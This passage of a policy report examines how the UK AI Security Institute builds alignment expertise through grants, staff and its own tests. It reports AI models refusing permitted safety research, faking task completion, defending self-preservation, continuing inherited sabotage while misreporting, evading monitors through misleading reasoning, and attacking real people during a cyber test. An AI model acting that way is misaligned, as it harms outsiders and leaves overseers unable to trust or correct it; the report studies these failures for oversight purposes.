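Each of these paths requires an official to understand new information, a difficulty that Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, two American scholars of business, studied in companies. *Innovation and Learning* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1989) proposed that firms pay for research partly to make discoveries and partly to learn from other people's, including those of university and government laboratories. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defined absorptive capacity as the ability to recognise the value of new outside information,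 assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. This ability depends largely on what the organisation's people already know. The paper cites an experiment in which students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did.

In simplified form, their model is:

*knowledge gained = own research + (absorptive capacity × outside research)*

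Absorptive capacity here is the share of outside research that an organisation can use, and it grows with the organisation's own research. If the share is close to zero, more outside research adds almost nothing. As a rule of thumb, an organisation learns from outside research roughly in proportion to the related research it does itself, though the papers don't establish a fixed ratio and the effect varies by field. In an easy field, any organisation can use the results. An organisation's own research matters more when the knowledge is complex, changes quickly, builds on earlier findings or is hard to write down. It also matters more when the outside researchers did not have the user's needs in mind, which Cohen and Levinthal think is truer of university laboratories than of contract laboratories. Grant-funded alignment research has most of these features.

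The study's evidence is indirect because its data, which covered 1,719 business units in 318 American manufacturing firms from 1975 to 1977, did not show what anyone had learned. Its argument was that if research builds the ability to learn, firms should do more of it where useful outside knowledge is plentiful and hard to absorb. Research managers had rated the relevance of 11 sciences to their industries on a seven-point scale. Each extra point for a basic science, such as physics, was associated with research spending that was higher by about 0.19% of sales. Each extra point for an applied science, such as metallurgy, was associated with spending that was lower by about 0.08% of sales. Computer science, though an applied field, had an effect similar to that of some basic sciences, perhaps because it was advancing so quickly. The pattern fits the theory, although firms close to basic science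 might also spend more because their research costs more or brings higher returns.

The 1990 paper also warns against relying on a single "gatekeeper" to follow outside research and explain it to the rest of an organisation. The others still need enough background to follow the explanation. When a field is changing quickly and nobody knows where a new finding will be useful, exposing many people to outside work is better than relying on one gatekeeper. For AISI, that would be a reason to spread grant sponsorship across the teams that test models.

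Hiring an expert or a consultant solves only part of the problem, since newcomers have to learn how the organisation works and what it needs. Waiting to invest is also risky. Cohen and Levinthal describe a "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field can no longer see what it is missing, and so never finds a reason to start again. A government with no alignment researchers could make the same mistake and sincerely believe that it doesn't need any.

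All this suggests that grants and in-house staff make each other more valuable. In *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, Aghion and Jaravel make a similar point about firms, crediting the 1989 paper with showing that the spread of knowledge between firms can make their research efforts complementary. Irving reached much the same view from practice. He told 80,000 Hours that he often advises other governments' institutes to build technical capacity by doing some research of their own, without trying to evaluate every risk, as AISI nearly does.

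AISI's work on AI control may be an example. Irving recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that no developer had control defences in place when AISI's researchers began, so they simulated some and attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed such monitors. Staff who had spent months breaking simulated monitors were presumably better prepared to judge real ones than people who had only read about them.

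### How far the finding applies to governments

The claim about learning should apply well to government staff, because it depends more on how people learn than on who employs them. A civil servant who has never trained a probe will have the same trouble with a paper about probes as an engineer who has never trained one.

The claim about spending applies less well to governments. A firm has a reason to invest in learning from outside research, because it may lose sales to a rival that does. A government institute has no sales, and ministers set its budget. If it misreads a paper and wrongly judges a model safe, it may not find out for years. So even if firms tend to invest in about as much absorptive capacity as they need, which Cohen and Levinthal doubt, there is little reason to expect a government to do so.

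In other ways, a government has an easier task than a firm. Firms try to keep valuable discoveries from competitors, whereas academic grantees usually want people to use their work, and government institutes can share methods with each other. AISI can also make contact with its staff a condition of a grant. This makes outside knowledge easier to obtain, but the government still needs staff who can understand it.

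### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a government funds 60 projects and wants each to produce a test that its assessors use, a recruit who joins them, or both. The percentages below are invented to show how the steps combine and are not estimates for the Alignment Project.

| Step | Projects left with an in-house team | Projects left without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Route to a test:** projects funded | 60 | 60 |
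| The project produces a method relevant to assessment (25%) | 15 | 15 |
| The method works outside the original experiment (40%) | 6 | 6 |
| Usable code arrives before it is out of date (50%) | 3 | 3 |
| Officials adapt it and run it on a real model (60% with a team, 10% without) | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| **Route to a recruit:** projects funded | 60 | 60 |
| The project includes someone with skills that an assessor needs (50%) | 30 | 30 |
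| That person wants a government job and qualifies for it (20%) | 6 | 6 |
| The government hires them into work that uses the skill (50% with a team, 10% without) | 3 | 0.6 |

A few projects might produce both a test and a recruit. Counting those once, about 4.7 of the 60 projects produce at least one of the two if the government has an in-house team to receive the results, and about 0.9 do if it doesn't. If the projects succeed or fail independently, a government without a team has a 40% chance of getting neither a test nor a recruit from the 60 projects, compared with less than 1% for a government with a team. The government without a team would have to fund more than 300 projects to match the other's yield through grants alone.

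The success rate at the last step is lower without a team for the reasons Cohen and Levinthal give. Nobody would notice a useful method or see when it gives a misleading result, and a lone recruit would have no colleagues who know the work. But the size of the gap depends entirely on the rates chosen. If officials without a team could manage 40% at the last step of both routes, their yield would rise to about 3.6 projects, and the team would add only about one more. The team's value therefore depends mainly on how well people who do no research of their own can use other people's. They might do quite well with a finished test that has clear instructions, but 10% may be too high for a method that needs judgment at every stage.

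Small errors in the rates also compound along each route. Halving every rate in the column with a team cuts its yield from 4.7 projects to about 0.5. Any estimate of what a portfolio of grants will contribute to assessment is therefore a product of several guesses.

### Irving's case for outside research

An in-house team can read published alignment research no matter who paid for it. Government grants therefore make the team more capable only if they bring it closer contact with researchers or pay for work that would not otherwise happen. Irving's argument is about the second possibility.

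When Irving left DeepMind for AISI, he thought most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, which have the strongest models and the most computing power. He calls this "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI*. Some research is easiest to do in a company, such as work that needs a full-scale training run or complete access to a leading model's internals. But people who do that research can come to think of it as the important part of the field. Irving writes that this, along with shared culture and "a dose of groupthink", keeps company safety work within "a fairly narrow space" of strategies, and nobody knows whether those strategies will be enough.

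In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said the leading companies all plan some mixture of training a model to have a good character, using models to help supervise other models, and watching closely for bad behaviour. He said they do hardly any theory because they have learned from decades of progress in machine learning to trust experiments. He worries that experiments on today's models will miss problems that appear only in much stronger ones.

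One of Irving's examples comes from experiments in which people debated the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who did not know them. The honest debater was supposed to win, but a dishonest one could make an argument so long and complicated that neither debater could find the flaw, and the judge had no good reason to reject it. A model explaining its work to a human assessor might mislead them in the same way. The study required no advanced model, so an outside group could have run it. But Beth Barnes ran it at OpenAI, where Irving had hired her, so companies have not always kept to a narrow range of research. Irving also has a stake in the argument, because he now leads research at an independent non-profit.

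His case is mainly about solving alignment. For assessment, it is most persuasive when applied to reading proposals and developing tests. A government that learns only from the companies, or hires only their former staff, will probably share any blind spot the companies have in common. Proposals from economists and mathematicians might reveal it. But the further a project is from what companies do, the less likely it is to produce a test for the models they have built, or a recruit who could soon run one. An assessor also has to know the companies' own methods thoroughly, because companies will present the results of those methods as evidence of safety.

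Irving told 80,000 Hours that another reason to keep researchers inside government is that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. When AISI presented its own findings alongside those of independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, foreign officials were more receptive than they would have been to the evaluators alone.

### Cavanaugh and Camilleri's objection

In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri called AISI's technical staff its "most critical asset" and warned against overstretching them. They wanted the institute to concentrate on what only it can do, and gave "becoming a research funder" as an example of what to avoid. They mentioned funding only in passing and did not consider what staff might learn from it. AISI had already been funding research for well over a year, so the remark makes most sense as advice to stop or do less.

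Running a research fund takes staff time. As a rough illustration, suppose that AISI's researchers spent half an hour on each of 800 first applications, ten hours with each of 101 shortlisted teams, and then an hour a month on each of 60 projects for 18 months. That comes to about 2,500 hours, or a year and a half of one person's work. For an institute with over 100 technical staff, this is a small share of total staff time even if the true figure is twice as high. But the work would fall mostly on the few people with enough experience to judge alignment research, who are also the people an assessment most needs. When a company offers early access to a new model, time spent with grantees could take them away from assessing it.

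Cavanaugh and Camilleri still want AISI to take some part in outside research. They propose that it work with ARIA, which already funds research, on one or more large problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. AISI would help set the priorities and lend its technical teams. Officials would still learn by working with outside researchers, perhaps in closer contact than a monthly call. If ARIA also chose the projects, AISI's staff would learn less from proposals, as happened with the Systemic Safety Grants. Lending out teams also takes time, so the proposal would change how AISI's experts spend their hours more than it would save them time.

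Their objection is strongest against the administrative work of running a fund. An assessor learns nothing about models by checking budgets and eligibility, and another public body could do that work. The objection is much weaker against sponsoring a project like the one in Tübingen, where an AISI evaluator might spend an hour a month learning how a model can tell that it is being tested. An hour a month on an auction theory project would be hard to justify as preparation for assessing a model.

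## What have government researchers found in their own tests for misalignment?

AISI's researchers have published two detailed studies in which they tested advanced models for misalignment. In the first, they tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In the second, they investigated why a model had acted against real people during one of the institute's own cyber tests. The papers also give enough detail about staff, software and access to trace where the institute got its ability to do this work, and whether the Alignment Project contributed.

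### Would a model sabotage safety research?

AI companies increasingly use their models as research assistants, including on work meant to keep later models safe. A model that quietly did this work badly could make later models more dangerous. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for a tendency to do this. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. The team could read the full chain of thought of the Anthropic models, but not of GPT-5.

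The researchers ran the tests with Petri, software from Anthropic in which one AI model tests another. The testing model (Sonnet 4.5 in this study) follows a written scenario, plays the human user, and makes up plausible results when the tested model opens a file or runs a command. It can also rewind the conversation and try again, for example after a refusal, which creates a new branch. If the tested model voices suspicion in one branch but not another, it is unclear whether to count it as having suspected a test. Souly and colleagues therefore reported separate figures for the last branch, any branch and the average across branches.

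Tests in the standard version of Petri could be unconvincing because the testing model sometimes gave its target suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. So the researchers intercepted the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to the company's servers. They used these to work out which tools Claude Code has and how it handles long sessions, then built an imitation of it that supposedly ran inside Anthropic.

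Each scenario combined four factors:

- the purpose of the research, which could be routine (making a model better at mathematics) or something a model might object to (making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or less quick to report people to the authorities)
- the activity, such as writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor
- whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different model
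- whether the tested model worked alone or with a user

In one combination, Sonnet 4.5 would work alone on training data meant to make Sonnet 4.5 less inclined to preserve itself. A model could sabotage the job by writing weak examples and reporting that it had finished. Changing one factor at a time let the researchers see which factors altered a model's behaviour.

### Checking the simulation against real work

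To test whether models could tell the simulation from real use, the researchers reconstructed real sessions from AISI's logs of its own staff using Claude Code. They had a model summarise the task in each session, then ran the same tasks through their simulation. They showed the three Claude models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which came from a test. The Opus 4.5 preview did best, answering correctly 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The other two did no better than guessing.

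The sabotage scenarios were easier to spot. Models could often tell them from AISI's everyday sessions, and tended to explain that the subject was more sensitive than ordinary coding. Souly and colleagues argue that some of this is unavoidable and may do little harm. If a company gave its model such work, the model might suspect a test there too, so the simulation would still represent its behaviour fairly. That argument holds only if the scenarios resemble the work that companies assign. AISI's logs are not enough to establish whether they do, because they come from a government institute and not from a company that trains frontier models.

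### No confirmed sabotage, but many refusals

The researchers found no confirmed case of sabotage. An automated grader flagged a small share of runs, but people who read the flagged transcripts judged them all false alarms, mostly because the model had given a reasonable justification for a less than ideal choice. With no true cases, the researchers had little to tune the grader on, so it is hard to know how well it would catch subtle sabotage.

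The researchers did find that Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to help. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. The purpose of the research affected refusals most. Whether the research would change the tested model or another one made no overall difference. Sometimes the models defended the behaviour that the research was meant to reduce, for example by writing that self-preservation could be valid and worth keeping. At other times they objected that an AI system should not help to train itself without human approval, which many safety researchers would consider a good instinct. When working alone, they often marked the task as complete without attempting it. Some started work after two or three automatic reminders.

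This also happened to AISI researchers in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help one researcher format scenario descriptions for this study. Another researcher wanted help editing transcripts so that models would report being in real use during a test. Sonnet 4.5 agreed only after reading a written justification of the research, and the Opus 4.5 preview refused even then.

An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage because the user knows about it and can respond, but it is still a problem for a company that relies on models to do safety work. According to UK AISI's *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a job advert from March 2026, Anthropic then tested for the refusals itself and fixed them in its next model. Employers use job adverts to promote their work, but AISI's later tests support the claim. This is a rare documented case of a government's misalignment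 test leading to a change in a model.

The researchers also counted how often models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. The Opus 4.5 preview did so in 12.7% of cases when it did not write out its reasoning first and 17.1% when it did. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. Even a passing mention counted, and models often went on to treat the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but this is weak evidence that it didn't suspect one, because the team could not see its reasoning.

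Although the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned tests less often, it was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at identifying them in some settings when the researchers asked it directly. A model can become better at recognising tests while mentioning them less, so an assessor who tracked only the mentions would wrongly conclude that the problem was shrinking.

Souly and colleagues describe their results as initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage. They acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident it won't be caught, or when it encounters a trigger they did not test. They tried a limited set of scenarios and examined only one way a misaligned model could do damage.

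UK AISI's April 2026 follow-up, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, expanded the set to 297 scenarios and tested four newer Claude models. The researchers again found no spontaneous sabotage, and the two newest models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused to help. To make up for some of the missing examples, the researchers also had another model begin an act of sabotage, cut the record off partway, and gave it to the tested model as if it were that model's own earlier work. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none.

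When Mythos Preview continued sabotage that was spelled out in the reasoning it inherited, its private reasoning disagreed with what it told the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI does not know why. A model would seldom inherit half-finished sabotage in real life, though it could when several models share a research project, so this is indirect evidence about risk. When asked, all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use.

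### The incident of July 2026

The second study came from the incident that led AISI to pause its highest-risk cyber tests. Three months after the follow-up, the institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that in ten of those runs an agent went beyond its task and took action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to compromise a public software project and deceive its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within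 an hour, but the activity had started three days earlier.

AISI accepts that its own set-up contributed. Nobody had explicitly told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs faulty instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also went outside the challenge's limits in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it. A week earlier, UK AISI had reported a milder warning sign, that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it.

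Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether this was an honest mistake. If it was, clearer information should have stopped the model. If the model would have carried on anyway, the problem lay in the model, and labelling the test better would not have solved it.

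### Resuming the task with edited information

Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took such a summary from just before a key step in the attack. They removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the people were real, that they had no connection with the exercise, that they were not authorised targets, and that the model was on the real internet.

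The researchers had the model resume the task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, with a version of Petri simulating the results so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model direct questions from the same summary, such as whether continuing would harm a real person. Only the added information differed between summaries, so they could attribute any change in the model's answers or actions to it. They resumed the task 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 times for each model.

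After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but with all 16 in place it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it stopped in most runs but continued in 3 of 25.

Other models showed the same gap. Six of the seven in this part of the study, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently continued attacking in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they saw clear evidence of the gap in three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

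Baines and colleagues had found a similar split between words and actions in their trading-ship experiment. The AISI result is more troubling because nobody had trained Mythos 5 to behave inconsistently and the original targets were real.

### How Mythos 5 justified the attack

The researchers then listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often models used each one when asked whether the person was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the person was not human, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as evidence of an invented world, although the year was 2026.

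Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the person was simulated, which allowed the task to continue. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. It also became more likely to call the person simulated the longer the attack went on. The researchers had another model judge whether new evidence could explain this, and in 18 of 25 runs it judged that the evidence suggested the person was real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

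Anthropic reached a similar view of Mythos 5 in September 2026, after studying separate incidents from its own testing. In July it had suggested that its models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said. In later tests, a monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident at Anthropic, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Chain of thought was essential to both investigations, but when a model reasons its way to a false belief, its chain of thought can also mislead whoever reads it.

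Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favours models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but they lacked the training records to test this. Anthropic, which has those records, found biased reasoning in some training runs, but it did not become more common as training went on, and the company could not identify a single root cause.

### Eight models in 100 scenarios

To see whether the July incident was isolated, the researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated cyber challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, to put the model in the position of an agent that has run out of permitted options. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outside party.

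| Model | Developer | Runs | Attempted the final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

Some of the low figures may be misleading. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model reasoned for so long that it ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs. GPT-5.5 never took the final step, but the main reasons it gave for stopping were practical obstacles, which a more capable model with the same inclinations might have got past. The main reason Opus 5 gave, by contrast, was that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

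The figures are harder to interpret because models may behave differently when they suspect a simulation or a test. A model that recognises its surroundings are simulated (simulation awareness) may attack more freely than it would in real life, while one that recognises it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may look safer than it is. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less, mentioned it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether those models are better aligned or only better at recognising the test.

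GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. The researchers left it out of the main analysis of the July incident because they could not trust conclusions drawn from the behavior of a model so aware of the simulation. They kept it in the 100 scenarios, with a warning.

They had designed those scenarios for an earlier assessment of the same model, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. In it, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) argued that the model's behaviour was still concerning. Attacking an outsider broke its instructions whether or not the outsider existed. It sometimes attacked a target it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its evidence for a simulation was false. For instance, it dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it had counted 63 characters. The researchers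 also reran the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks, adding one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks that reached the most severe stage fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The added sentence helped a great deal, but an agent that ignores it in about one run in twelve still needs outside restraints.

The figures also depend heavily on the scenarios. In Anthropic's simulation of its own Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attempted the final step in 1% of runs or fewer. Both results can be right, since the set-ups and the definitions of harm differ, but an official who saw only one would form a very different impression of Mythos 5.1 from an official who saw only the other. Järviniemi and colleagues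 studied only cyber challenges and say they have no evidence on how far the behaviour extends to other work.

### Where the ingredients came from

| Ingredient | Sabotage study | Incident study | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Five, all at AISI | Six, all at AISI | Hiring |
| Testing software | Petri, plus AISI's imitation of Claude Code | AISI's internal version of Petri | A company's tool, adapted in-house |
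| Threat model | Earlier papers on sabotage by AI systems | The July incident | Companies and non-profits; AISI's own experience |
| Real-world material | AISI's usage logs | Transcripts of the incident | In-house |
| Access to models | Full reasoning for Anthropic's models only | Full reasoning for all models | Companies |
| Outside review | None reported | METR | A non-profit, by agreement |

Four people, Alexandra Souly, Robert Kirk, Abby D'Cruz and Xander Davies, worked on both studies. AISI lists the paper by Souly and colleagues under its Red Team. According to the job advert, the sabotage tests were run by a sub-team, the Alignment Red Team, which AISI recruits for directly. The same small group wrote the assessment of GPT-6 Astra, so a few people did most of the misalignment testing described here.

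Petri, which Anthropic released, runs on Inspect, AISI's own testing framework, as The Decoder reported. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation non-profit, so that people will see the tool's results as neutral. Petri's lead author, Kai Fronsdal, is a research affiliate of AISI and helped to write the GPT-6 Astra assessment. Kirk co-wrote *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) with Anthropic researchers. AISI's assessors seem to have gained much of their outside knowledge through such joint work.

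AISI also relied on Anthropic's models to run the tests. Sonnet 4.5 played the user in the sabotage study, and Opus 5 ran the simulations in the incident study and classified the results, including its own. The idea that a model might sabotage research came partly from papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the non-profit Apollo Research.

The companies also supplied the models, under voluntary arrangements that they can change. In September 2026, during the incident investigation, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. But Anthropic cooperated closely on the incident. A few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts, and AISI is sharing them with METR for an independent review. Neither study credits a contractor with any of the work.

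### Did the Alignment Project contribute?

Nothing in either study can be traced to the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* shows that the institute shared the first findings of the sabotage study on 26 November 2025 and announced its first grantees on 19 February 2026, so the Project could not have contributed to that study. The incident study came out on 23 October, eight months after the announcement, so a contribution was possible but would have had to be quick. Järviniemi and colleagues do not mention the Project when they describe their methods, and they cite no work from the seven projects that AISI or the grantees have described publicly, not even the paper by Baines and colleagues, which has a similar finding.

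The one connection is that AISI's assessors were reading a researcher's work before the institute funded it. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on test awareness by Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem, and Abdelnabi now helps to lead the Alignment Project's grant in Tübingen on the same subject. The grant therefore pays for more research in a direction the assessors already considered useful.

The people who ran the fund also seem to have had little to do with these tests. UK AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* lists Alignment and Red Team as separate teams. The alignment team supported the grantees, while the Red Team produced the sabotage tests. Irving, who spoke publicly for the fund, is not an author of either study. This evidence is not conclusive, because AISI drew its research sponsors from its own researchers, who may have included some of the assessors. If none of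 the assessors were sponsors, the sponsors had to pass on what they learned before it could improve a test.

The fund is still at an early stage, and the Tübingen team could yet find a reliable way to suppress a model's recognition of a test, which both studies lacked. AISI could then run the same 100 scenarios again, with Anthropic's permission, to see whether Opus 5.5 still never attacks.

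## Can governments hire and keep alignment researchers?

AISI's own staff wrote both of its detailed studies of misalignment, and a handful of people did most of the work. A government that wants more studies like these has to recruit and keep people whom AI companies also want. AISI has recruited well, helped by an exemption to the usual civil service rules, but has found it harder to keep people.

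### Hiring outside the usual rules

The British civil service normally fills its jobs through fair and open competition, which is slow. When AISI advertised for a new director in June 2026, applicants had to send a CV and a statement of up to 750 words, wait for their applications to be screened, and then complete a take-home task, an exercise with staff, a "fireside chat" and a panel interview.

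AI researchers expect much faster hiring. In their field, going from application to starting work normally takes one week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). AISI took the problem to the Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, in 2024.

The law allows the Commission to exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. AISI's parent department argued that the institute had to start work quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills it needed. The Commission normally considers senior exemptions one at a time, but for AISI it tried a "class approval", which let the institute make several appointments of an agreed type without seeking approval for each one. In return, AISI had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural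 interviews and report whom it had appointed. The Commission first allowed a small number of posts, raised the limit once it was satisfied with the reporting, and has since offered the same arrangement to other public bodies.

Open competition exists partly to stop officials from giving jobs to their friends, a real risk in a field where many people already know each other. The Commission relies on the interviews, its own monitoring and publishing senior appointees' names to guard against this favouritism.

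### Two-year terms

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* names 15 people whose appointments AISI reported between April and October 2025. The first, in April 2025, included Vicky Langstone, Head of Testing, and Benjamin Hilton, Head of Alignment. All 15 have temporary 24-month appointments. AISI didn't use the separate exemption for highly specialist skills for any of them.

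Pay Band 2 is normally the grade of a director in a government department. The list also includes people in lower grades who earn as much, which is presumably why it contains several software and research engineers. It leaves out AISI's lower-paid recruits. Departments can usually approve temporary appointments below that level themselves, so more of AISI's staff may be on fixed terms than the list shows.

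The terms of the Head of Testing and the Head of Alignment will end in about April 2027 if they began when AISI reported them. Some of the Alignment Project's grants run until 2028, so an official who has followed a project from the start could be gone before the researchers finish. AISI can ask to extend an appointment, but each extension at this level needs the Civil Service Commission's approval, according to the Commission's *Exceptions*. Another exemption allows a department to make a temporary appointee permanent. Neither step looks especially difficult, but a researcher with other offers may not wait for the outcome.

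Fixed terms also help with recruitment, since some people who would never consider a civil service career will spend two years in public service. But security vetting can take up much of that time. The AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* says that the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, and that not every job requires vetting. For jobs that do, the two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who moves to the UK for a two-year term might therefore not qualify for clearance until the term is ending.

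The Commission gave the larger allowance to AISI's parent department. In July 2026, Computer Weekly reported that AISI would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. At the end of November, its website still listed it under the old department. If the move goes ahead, the new department may have to agree its own allowance with the Commission.

### Staff, budget and pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has about 200 staff, according to its June 2026 job advert, *Director AISI*. Over 100 are technical, and the rest work on policy, operations and national security. Its parent department, DSIT (2026), told Parliament that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by March 2026.

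The government's 2025 spending review gave AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That would be £60 million a year if spread over four years. This fits an Associated Press report, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), which put the American centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget.

AISI pays its technical staff a civil service salary plus a "technical talent allowance". One of its job adverts, *Cyber Security researcher*, gives these bands:

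| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £29,280–£39,280 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

The allowance lets AISI pay a senior researcher at Level 7 more than twice the civil service salary for the job. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base salary. At Level 7 it is about £19,900 a year, but would be about £42,000 if it also covered the allowance. The advertised salary for AISI's director, who helps to run the whole institute, is £100,000 to £162,500, so some researchers may earn more than their director.

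The pay gap between AISI and the AI companies is hard to express as a single figure, because the companies pay partly in shares, whose value can rise enormously. Shares are also the part of the package that other employers find hardest to match, and AISI can't offer them at all. Resolution, Irving's new non-profit, has far more money per researcher than most charities and says it pays well above what other non-profits and universities do, but it told applicants that it would not match the shares that leading AI companies offer.

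AISI's leaders regard pay as a problem. In July 2026 they advertised a job, with a salary of £44,620, for someone to work full-time on pay, allowances and retention. The AI Security Institute's *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* describes these as "top priorities" for the director and chief technical officer, in a labour market very different from that of most of the civil service. The advert is better evidence than most on the subject, because an employer trying to attract applicants has little reason to reveal that it struggles to keep staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who warned against overstretching AISI's technical staff, expect that putting less emphasis on testing models before release would free some of those staff's time.

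### The American centre

AISI's American counterpart, US CAISI, has had much less money and even more trouble keeping a leader. Congress gave it $10 million for the 2026 financial year, out of $55 million for AI work at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter from members of Congress. IFP, an American think tank that wants the centre to have a larger budget, also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026, and puts US CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million.

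IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 29 people and $15 million for about 43, with nothing left for computing. IFP estimates that a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year, and that doing everything the government has asked of it would take $84 million. The administration requested $27 million for 2027. IFP calculates that the centre would have $850 million a year if America spent the same share of its government budget on this work as Britain does.

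The difference arises because Britain has paid for more people, and has little to do with salaries. IFP assumes a typical technical salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. AISI's top technical salary of £145,000 is worth about $193,000. American agencies also have special powers to pay senior scientists more.

US CAISI has not had stable leadership either. The Associated Press reported that the administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July, three months after being chosen, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of the parent agency has since doubled as acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that by November the centre had lost other staff and stopped publishing its research, and that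 its officials were reporting informally to a White House office. By then it had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish, but would not by itself keep a director from leaving.

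### What £27 million would buy in salaries

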